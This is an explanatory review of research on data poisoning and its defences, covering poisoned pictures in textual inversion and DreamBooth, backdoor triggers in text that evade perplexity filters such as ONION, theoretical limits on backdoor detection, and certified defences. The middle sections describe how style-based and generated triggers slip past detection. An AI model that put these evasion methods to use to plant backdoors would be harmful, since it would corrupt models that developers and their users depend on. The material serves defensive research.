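Textual inversion teaches a diffusion model a new concept, such as a particular toy, from a few pictures. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent one new word and leaves the model itself unchanged. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies why small changes to those pictures disrupt the process.

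Training reduces the average error in the model's noise predictions:

L = average of ‖ε̂(z_t, t) − ε‖²

Here z_t is the compressed image with the noise of step t mixed in, ε is that noise, and ε̂ is the model's prediction of it. A typical poison instead changes the picture, within a fixed bound, to raise L.

Neither training nor poisoning has much effect at the noisiest steps, where the input is almost pure noise. The model can predict that noise well whatever the picture shows, so the error is too small for it to learn from. Styborski and colleagues measured the error of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images. Poisoning raised the error at low and middle noise levels but left it unchanged at high ones.

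The poison also made training focus less on the object. With clean pictures, textual inversion reduced the error mainly on the toy. With poisoned pictures, it reduced the error by the same proportion on the toy and the background, so the new word also encoded irrelevant patterns.

Styborski and colleagues propose a defence, Safe-Zone Training, that uses both findings. It compresses the pictures with JPEG, trains only on the noisier half of the steps, and counts errors only on the object and just around it. They tested it on 101 concepts with six poisons. The table gives DINOv2 similarity, which compares the latent features of the generated images with those of the clean training pictures. A higher score means the model learned the concept better. Regen and PDMPure are diffusion purifiers.

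| Defence | Clean pictures | Poisoned pictures, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Regen | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| PDMPure | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| AdvClean | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Noisier steps only | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Errors on the object only | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| JPEG and noisier steps | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| JPEG and errors on the object | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Safe-Zone Training | 0.48 | 0.46 |

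The two diffusion purifiers failed in different ways. After PDMPure, clean and poisoned pictures scored almost the same, so it seems to have removed most of the poison's effect, but it also removed much of what made the object recognisable. Regen did not harm clean pictures, but it hardly helped with poisoned ones. Styborski and colleagues ran Regen at its default settings, and a stronger setting might have removed more of the poison.

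JPEG compression worked better than both purifiers, recovering about two thirds of the lost similarity. In tests by Branch and colleagues on poisoned classifiers, it had matched them. Styborski and colleagues found that compression turned the perturbation's two-peaked distribution of pixel changes into something close to random error. This suggests that the poison depended on precisely tuned values.

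Safe-Zone Training brought the score back to the level of undefended training on clean pictures. Most of the gain came from combining JPEG with restricting training to the object, and restricting it to noisier steps added only another 0.01. That combination is practical for a handful of pictures, but a developer training a classifier on millions of images would have to find the object in each one, and a classifier has no noise steps to choose from.

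None of the six poisons was designed to beat Safe-Zone Training. An attacker who knew about the defence could target the noisier steps or concentrate the poison on the object, though the small errors at the noisier steps would leave little to exploit.

### Protection designed to survive purification

DreamBooth also teaches a model from a few pictures, but it fine-tunes the model itself. People can use it to generate convincing images of a particular person from ordinary portraits. *Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four face-protection methods still worked after someone purified the protected photographs.

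The table gives identity scores, which measure how similar the generated faces are to the real person, according to a face-recognition network. A lower score means better protection, and unprotected photographs scored 0.69. The simple filters smooth an image while keeping its edges, and require no machine learning. GrIDPure adapts DiffPure to larger images by purifying overlapping patches in many short rounds.

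| Protection | Not purified | Simple filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Purification removed most of the protection from the three methods that had initially worked. These figures come from one person's photographs and 30 generated images per prompt, so small differences between purifiers mean little. The researchers report the same overall pattern for other people.

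HF-ADB's fine, ripple-like noise tended to remain after purification, but the method protected images poorly even before they were purified. Traces of a perturbation in a cleaned image therefore don't prove that the poison still works. The researchers also combined HF-ADB with SimAC, hoping for protection that was both effective and durable, but DiffPure defeated the combination too.

Diffusion purifiers did much better here than in the textual-inversion study. The studies used different purifiers, training methods and measures, so it is impossible to tell from them which of these made the difference.

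Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, tried to make image protection that survives purification. They considered tuning the perturbation to pass through the purifier intact, but judged this too difficult because the purifier's random variation from run to run was far larger than the perturbation.

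Their method, AntiPure, attacks the purifier instead. It tries to make the purifier add visible flaws to the photograph, which DreamBooth then learns along with the face. Yang and colleagues explain why even this has limited effect:

- Stable Diffusion has an encoder that compresses images and is easy to mislead. The purifier works directly on pixels and has no such component.
- The purifier's parameters are fixed. A poisoned photograph can distort what DreamBooth learns, but it can't teach the purifier anything.
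- A diffusion model settles an image's broad structure at high noise levels. Purification starts below those levels, so the attack can mostly change only fine detail.

The next table shows identity scores on a set of celebrity portraits after different amounts of purification with GrIDPure. Unprotected, unpurified photographs scored 0.694.

| Purification rounds | Anti-DreamBooth | AntiPure |
|---|---|---|
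| 10 | 0.602 | 0.636 |
| 20 | 0.635 | 0.627 |
| 30 | 0.647 | 0.608 |
| 40 | 0.639 | 0.599 |

More purification weakened Anti-DreamBooth at first but made AntiPure stronger, so a developer who suspects that an image is still poisoned might make things worse by purifying it again. But the effect is modest. After 40 rounds, the score was still about 86% of that for unprotected photographs, and purification alone may account for part of the drop. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AntiPure may not hide who the person is, but say the generated images are flawed enough for people to tell they are fake. AntiPure also requires full access to the purifier.

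Someone poisoning a classifier could use AntiPure to ruin purified training data, but not to keep a backdoor's signal intact. Yang and colleagues' reason for abandoning the other approach is encouraging for defenders because it suggests that a faint signal is hard to preserve through a diffusion purifier, even for an attacker who plans for purification. This difficulty matters less for an attacker who puts the signal in the larger content of a generated picture.

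### Fluent poison in text

Poisoned text is a closer counterpart to natural-looking poisoned images. A language model writes a whole poisoned sentence without starting from a clean original, and a diffusion model makes a new picture in much the same way. A defender who looks for unnatural samples has to find something odd in the output of a model trained to produce ordinary-looking text or images.

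The usual measure of odd wording is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words of a text hard to predict:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of words, and p is the probability that the model gives each word, given the words before it. ONION, a defence described in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), calculates the perplexity of the full text with GPT-2, a small language model, then deletes each word in turn and recalculates it. A large change suggests that the deleted word didn't belong.

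If an attacker's trigger is the meaningless word "cf", the sentence "The acting cf was superb" might have a perplexity of 900, which falls to 80 when ONION deletes "cf" (both figures are invented). The trigger stands out because it is one strange word in an otherwise normal sentence.

A trigger can also be the style of the whole text. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) describes one attack that uses a paraphrasing model to rewrite sentences in Biblical style, and another that rewrites them to follow a particular grammatical pattern. Deleting a single word would leave most of the style or grammar in place. Similarly, when a signal runs through a whole generated picture, a defender has no patch to cut out.

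Kirci and Gursoy kept the labels correct and found that these attacks worked better when they poisoned texts that were hard for another classifier to label. *Wicked Oddities* describes a similar benefit from choosing the right natural images for clean-label image attacks.

Tests of perplexity defences mostly support the comparison. *AdvBDGen* (2024) trained a generator to work a trigger into the wording of each prompt, so the trigger varied between prompts. The poisoned prompts did not have unusually high perplexity under GPT-2 or Gemma 2B, two small language models, and the researchers concluded that perplexity was not a useful defence. They compared perplexity with and without the trigger but didn't report a detection rate, so their result doesn't show how many poisoned prompts a filter would catch at a given rate of false alarms.

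They also tested fixed triggers, which are the same in every prompt. Carelessly designed ones raised perplexity, but a well-designed one evaded the measure too, so an attacker doesn't need a generator to get past this defence.

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded after ONION had processed the text. The paper's own attack, Paraesthesia, uses an emotional style as the trigger. It succeeded 98.25–100% of the time on a collection of news articles, depending on the victim's model, and every time on a collection of short questions. An older attack called CBA succeeded only 25.75–49.63% of the time on the news articles and 1.60–50.20% on the questions. Another older attack still succeeded every time on the news articles, so an emotional style was not the only way to evade ONION.

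These results are consistent with *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), which concludes that perplexity-based defences are insufficient against triggers made of whole sentences or grammatical patterns.

The text results give good reason to doubt any defence that relies on poison looking strange, but little reason to doubt latent-feature filters. Perplexity measures only whether a text looks natural to a language model that has never seen the poison, while latent-feature filters use a network trained on the poison. One of these filters, spectral signatures, weakened GDP even though GDP's base images look natural.

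### Incidents outside the laboratory

In the studies discussed so far, the researchers made and planted the poison themselves. None documents an attacker putting diffusion-made poison into a real training set, so the studies can't show whether anyone has tried this or how often it happens.

The closest thing to real-world evidence comes from image-protection tools. In 2025, the University of Cambridge put the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million. Some of the resulting pictures have probably ended up in training data, since artists use the tools on work they publish. But download counts don't show how many pictures artists protected, how many of those developers collected, or whether the pictures damaged a model. Even a proven case would not be an example of generated poison, because these pictures are altered artworks.

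A lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence that none had happened, because a report requires someone to notice the poisoning, trace it to the training data and make it public. Routine accuracy tests would miss most backdoors and targeted attacks. If an attack caused a visible mistake, the developer might take it for an ordinary error. A developer who found the cause might still choose not to publish it.

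A lack of public reports is reassuring only if people are likely to detect and disclose attacks. Suppose that 20 attacks had taken place, each with an independent 5% chance of leading to a public report (both numbers are invented for illustration). The chance of no reports would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each attack had a 50% chance of leading to a report, the chance of no reports would be about one in a million.

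Better detection would make the absence of reports more informative, but only for the kinds of poison the detector covers. A developer could run LightShed on a web crawl to estimate how many Nightshade images the crawl contains. Finding none would be little evidence against a private attack that uses a different signal, because LightShed was trained on the output of public tools.

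## What theory can and cannot guarantee

Theory can cover every attack within a stated limit, including those that no one has thought to try in an experiment. One result is that no detector can recognise every possible backdoor. Another is that a developer can sometimes prove that a small enough amount of poison won't change a prediction. Each result rests on assumptions, and poison made with a diffusion model satisfies only some of them.

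### Why no detector can recognise every backdoor

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. Methods from robust statistics find bad samples by relying on knowledge of how clean data are distributed, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs. They also point out that a trigger is like any other feature, in that some images have it and the network learns to associate it with a label.

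In their main example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards answering "cat". They suggest that an attacker could use a diffusion model to embed the hats so well that the pictures would look unmodified even to a person.

Some triggers occur naturally, without an attacker planting them. A model trained on ordinary ImageNet tends to classify a picture as "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to it, and deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10.

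Suppose an attacker fills one dataset with pictures of cats in hats, and another dataset contains identical pictures because people enjoy taking them. A filter that examines only the files must treat both datasets the same way, so it either misses the attack or discards legitimate photographs.

Khaddaj and colleagues support this argument with examples, not a formal proof. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related result. Their detector has to decide whether a training set contains poison. It knows the exact distribution of clean data, which no real defender does, but not the attacker's strategy. To keep its error rate at or below α whatever the attacker does, it needs a training set of at least N samples:

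N ≥ ½ log 2α + √(¼ (log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) · log(1/2α))

|X| is the number of possible samples, and β limits how far the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10^7,398 possible images. With an error rate of 10% and an overlap of up to one half, the detector would need about 10^3,699 training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

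If β is 0, no poisoned sample could occur as a clean one, and the obstacle disappears. But assuming that β is 0 is harder to justify when the poison looks like an ordinary photograph with the right label.

This theorem proves that, for every detector, some combination of clean data and attack defeats it. That combination may differ between detectors, so the theorem doesn't prove that one attack defeats them all, or that anyone could build the defeating attack with a diffusion model. It therefore can't show that GDP evades spectral signatures, and in Souri and colleagues' experiments that filter cut the backdoor's success by about two thirds. Pichler and colleagues also say that detection can work in specific scenarios.

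Pichler and colleagues also found that almost all defence studies test only backdoored models and don't report how often the defence raises a false alarm on a clean one. This omission is serious because a detector that flags every strong feature would do well in such a test.

### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues make detection possible by assuming that the trigger has a stronger effect on the model than any other feature shared by the same number of images. They define g(k) as the model's average output on images with a given feature when exactly k training images have that feature. The output here is a margin, which is higher when the model favours the image's label more clearly. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

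s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more training picture of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, while one more picture with grass in it changes little. A successful backdoor must be strong at some value of k, because the trigger has no effect without poison and controls the model's output with enough poison.

The researchers measured strength by training 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and estimating how much each training image affected the prediction for every other. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another and removed the highest-scoring images. They proved that the exact version of this search finds the poison if the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough. The exact search is too slow to use, so their experiments used an approximation.

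The tests covered four attacks with false labels and four with correct ones. After the filtering, accuracy on triggered images was between 83% and 85% in all eight tests, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In one test with correct labels, accuracy on triggered images was 52.08% without a defence, 52.27% after SPECTRE, 71.93% after spectral signatures and 84.66% after the new method.

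At first, the assumption failed in one of the eight tests. Half of the dataset already contained so much poison that one more poisoned image made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller subsets fixed this.

Generating an image doesn't by itself violate the assumption, because strength depends on an image's effect on the model, not its appearance. InvLBA's signal worked almost every time on a reduced CIFAR-10, so it may well have been the strongest feature in that dataset. The proof doesn't cover GDP's backdoor, because the definition identifies poisoned images by the trigger they contain and GDP keeps its trigger out of the training images. GDP's backdoor also succeeded just under half the time, so a natural feature found in 50 images could be stronger. These are inferences from the definitions, since the tests included neither attack.

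### Limits on what a poisoner can hide

Some theoretical results about undetectable backdoors assume an attacker with more power than a poisoner. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Only someone with a secret key can activate the backdoor. The attacker in that proof runs the training or manipulates its randomness, whereas a poisoner only supplies data.

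In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that poisoners who work only through labels can't achieve this kind of secrecy. Suppose an attacker labels some inputs as triggers and others as normal, and training on them teaches the model to tell the two apart. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers about equally well. If the rule were too complex for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training could not have taught it to the model either. Kaneko's experiments on four language models were consistent with the proof.

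The proof offers little help against clean-label poison made with diffusion models. It does not cover training inputs that the attacker has optimised, such as those GDP produces. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and it concerns reconstructing the trigger rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses a game in which the defender must distinguish a backdoored function from the original. The trigger is picked at random, because an attacker who could choose it would find it too easy to insert an undetectable backdoor. Real attackers choose their triggers, so a defender who can win this game may still fail against them.

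### How certified denoising works

A certificate avoids the problem of detection, because it limits what poison can do without identifying it.

*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024), the first version of the certified-denoising paper mentioned earlier, obtains such a proof using a diffusion purifier. The defender adds random noise to every training image, denoises them with an off-the-shelf diffusion model and trains a classifier on the results. The defender repeats this many times with fresh noise, and the classifiers vote on each test image.

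The guarantee comes from the noise. Two datasets that differ only slightly become almost indistinguishable under enough noise, so classifiers trained on them must vote in almost the same way. The diffusion model's job is to make the noisy images usable again, which preserves accuracy. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of the winning label's share of the votes, the prediction is safe against any change to the training set smaller than

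R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If σ is 0.25 and 95% of the votes are for "stop", R is 0.25 × 1.645, or about 0.41. If no label gets more than half of the votes, the method gives no certificate.

R limits the ℓ2 size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Hong and colleagues promised protection for a wider family of measures in their original abstract, but in a June 2025 revision they state the guarantee for ℓ2 only.

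Producing the certificates required training 10,000 models, each of which took 15 seconds on a fast graphics processor. Their clean accuracy fell from 92% to 58% as the noise increased. A developer who denoises the data once and trains one model still purifies the data but gets no certificate.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Most clean-label attacks limit the change to each colour value instead of the ℓ2 size of the whole change. A 32×32 colour image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values. If an attacker changes every one of them by the full 16/255, the ℓ2 size is

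√(3,072 × (16/255)²) ≈ 3.48

Hong and colleagues cite a certified radius of 0.1, about 35 times smaller, for their tests on fine-tuned models. A change of 0.1 spread evenly over one image moves each pixel value by less than half a brightness step.

The gap widens with more poisons, because Hong and colleagues define the distance between two datasets as the sum of the changes to all images. With fifty poisons, each changed by the full bound, the distance is about 174. Treating the whole dataset as one long list of values gives a distance of about 25, which is still far outside the radius.

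More noise would not easily close this gap. At σ = 1.0, the highest noise level in the main tests, a radius of 3.48 would require about 99.97% of the classifiers to agree, assuming that the noise and the change use the same pixel scale, and would cover only one fully altered image. At this noise level, classifiers trained from scratch labelled only about 40–50% of clean test images correctly.

The certificate therefore doesn't explain the good results that Hong and colleagues report, which come from experiments. The table shows two attacks on classifiers trained from scratch. In both, the attacker poisons 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and knows the victim's architecture. Each cell gives attack success, followed by clean accuracy.

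| Attack and limit | No defence | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew, 16/255 per value | 65.0% / 92.3% | 9.0% / 86.5% | 3.0% / 71.9% | 9.0% / 46.0% |
| Sleeper Agent, 16/255 per value | 35.0% / 92.4% | 17.0% / 86.1% | 8.0% / 73.0% | 9.5% / 47.0% |
| Witches' Brew, ℓ2 limit | 71.0% / 92.2% | 54.0% / 86.4% | 10.0% / 72.3% | 11.0% / 46.7% |
| Sleeper Agent, ℓ2 limit | 40.5% / 92.4% | 66.5% / 84.4% | 19.5% / 71.8% | 13.0% / 46.8% |

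Light denoising worked well against the usual attacks, which limit the change to each value, and lowered accuracy by about six points. It did much worse against attacks with an ℓ2 limit, which can concentrate their change on fewer values, and Sleeper Agent's success rate even rose. Stronger noise stopped most of these attacks but made the classifier much less accurate. At σ = 0.5 the model misclassified more than half of all images, so some of the remaining attack successes are probably ordinary mistakes.

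Results were better for fine-tuned models. On CIFAR-10, denoising at σ = 0.1 cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of larger images in 200 classes, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time at that setting, and reducing its success rate to between 10% and 15% required σ = 0.25.

The proof also covers only targeted poisoning. It assumes an unaltered test image, so it does not apply to an image with a backdoor trigger, although denoising often weakened backdoors in practice.

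Hong and colleagues observe that the attacks often failed even at sizes far larger than their proof could certify. Either current attacks are much weaker than the worst possible one, or a better proof could certify larger changes.

### The gap for generated base images

The certificate compares a model trained on the poisoned images with a model trained on the same images before the attacker changed them. Hong and colleagues assume that the attacker takes base images from the ordinary data and makes limited changes to them, so the base images themselves are harmless. GDP, however, generates its base images to help the attack.

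Suppose an attacker adds 50 generated images of speed-limit signs to a dataset and then makes a tiny change to each. A certificate might prove that these changes made no difference to how the model labels a particular stop sign. But if adding the images had already caused the model to label it "speed limit", the certificate would guarantee that wrong label. The proof would still be correct, because its "clean" dataset already includes the generated images.

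The defender could instead compare the poisoned dataset with one that never contained the generated images. If each generated image replaced a photograph, the distance would include the whole difference between the two. If that difference were typically 0.25 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1 (an invented figure), the distance would be about 14 per image, or 140 times the radius of 0.1. If the attacker added the images without replacing any, the distance would be undefined, because it measures only changes to existing images.

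This gap is an inference from the guarantee's wording, since Hong and colleagues did not test generated base images. The gap matters less in practice if GDP's base images do very little harm before the pixel change, but the certificate can't establish that.

### Voting among separately trained models

Limiting the number of poisons instead of the size of each change closes this gap. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate groups, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote. An added image enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote, whether it is a photograph, a generated picture or random noise. This holds only if the rule that assigns an image to a group depends on that image alone, so that adding one doesn't move others between groups.

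Suppose 250 classifiers vote on a photograph of a stop sign:

| Situation | Stop | Speed limit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 140 | 80 | 30 |
| 29 votes changed | 111 | 109 | 30 |
| 30 votes changed | 110 | 110 | 30 |

The attacker does best by turning "stop" votes into "speed limit" votes, since each switch narrows the lead by two. Adding 29 images therefore cannot overturn a lead of 60, but a thirtieth can produce a tie. If the tie-breaking rule favours "stop", the prediction stays the same even with 30.

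Replacing an image counts as removing one and adding another. The two images may belong to different groups, so one replacement can change two votes. The guarantee for the same stop sign therefore covers only 14 replacements, or 15 with a favourable tie-break. Altering an image also counts as replacing it.

The guarantee extends to backdoors, provided the trigger would not work on a model trained without poison, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. A tennis ball used as a trigger could fail this condition, because it can change a clean model's prediction.

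Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. GDP used 25 or 50 poisons on CIFAR-10, so this certificate doesn't rule the attack out. The attack could still fail, because a certificate gives the minimum protection, and spreading 50 poisons over many groups could leave each classifier with too few to matter.

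The drawback is lower accuracy, because each of the 250 classifiers trains on only 200 CIFAR-10 images. Hong and colleagues tested a later voting method, run-off election, which also trains 250 classifiers. It reduced Witches' Brew's success rate to 10%, but clean accuracy was only 70.2%, compared with about 92% for an undefended model. Khaddaj and colleagues explain that such losses are hard to avoid because many useful features occur in only a few training images, so a method that ignores any small group of images will ignore those features too.

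*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each image in several classifiers. Each classifier then has more data to learn from, but each poisoned image can also affect more than one of them.

### Differentially private training

DP-SGD, which limits each sample's influence on a single model, was developed to protect privacy. Its guarantee is a limit on how much one sample can change the probability of any outcome. If A is the training method and D and D′ are datasets that differ by one sample, then for any set of outcomes O

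P[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. For poisoning, O can be the set of all models that give the attacker's answer on the chosen image. The limit applies no matter how natural the poisoned images look.

The guarantee weakens quickly with more poisons, because the inequality applies again for each one. After k poisons, the limit on the attacker's success is

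e^(kε) · q + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

where q is the chance of that answer without poison. The table uses ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the setting in Hong and colleagues' comparison, and assumes that q is 1%.

| Poisons | Upper limit on attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 4 | Above 100%, so no guarantee |

Even with δ at zero, keeping the increase below a factor of ten for 50 poisons would require an ε of about 0.046, which means far more noise and a less accurate model. Hong and colleagues report that an earlier certificate of this kind for CIFAR-10 was valid only if the attacker tampered with a single training sample.

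In practice, DP-SGD did much better than its guarantee. With 500 poisons, it reduced Witches' Brew's success to 4.0% and Sleeper Agent's to 5.0%. Clean accuracy fell by about 16 to 18 points, to 76.0% and 74.8% respectively, a far larger loss than with the milder setting that Souri and colleagues tried against GDP.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Newer work tries to certify ordinary training, without voting or added noise. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates how far any permitted change to the data could move a model's parameters during training. The calculation covers an attacker who knows the data, the architecture and the training settings. It also applies to privacy and to removing someone's data from a model. A developer could in principle combine it with voting.

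*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims for certificates that are both sound and complete. A sound method never certifies a prediction that a permitted attack could change. A complete method also certifies every prediction that no permitted attack could change, so a failure to certify reveals a real weakness. Most other certificates are only sound, so a prediction they fail to certify may still be safe from every permitted attack. The paper's method turns training into a mixed-integer program. Optimisation problems of this type usually become much harder to solve as they grow, which is an obstacle for large image models.

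*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) comes closest to describing a realistic clean-label attack. Its certificate sets separate limits on the number of altered samples and on the changes to each image, each label and the test image. Earlier methods typically certified only one of these limits at a time. The defence trains each model on a random sample of the data with added noise and averages the models' predictions.

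Random sampling alone can protect against any kind of poison when many models each train on their own sample and vote on the label. Suppose an attacker replaces 50 of 50,000 images and each model trains on 500 random draws. About 61% of the models then train on no poisoned images, so the attacker can influence at most 39% of the votes. A label that would have won 95% of the votes without poison still gets at least 55%. With 5,000 draws per model, more than 99% of the models train on at least one poisoned image, and this protection disappears. But with only 500 draws per model, a label would rarely win 95% of the votes on a dataset like CIFAR-10.

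Adding noise can strengthen this guarantee when each change is small, because even a model trained on a poisoned image may then turn out much as if it had been trained on the original. Replacing a photograph with a generated image is a large change, so the noise would probably add little, and the guarantee would depend almost entirely on how many images the attacker controls.
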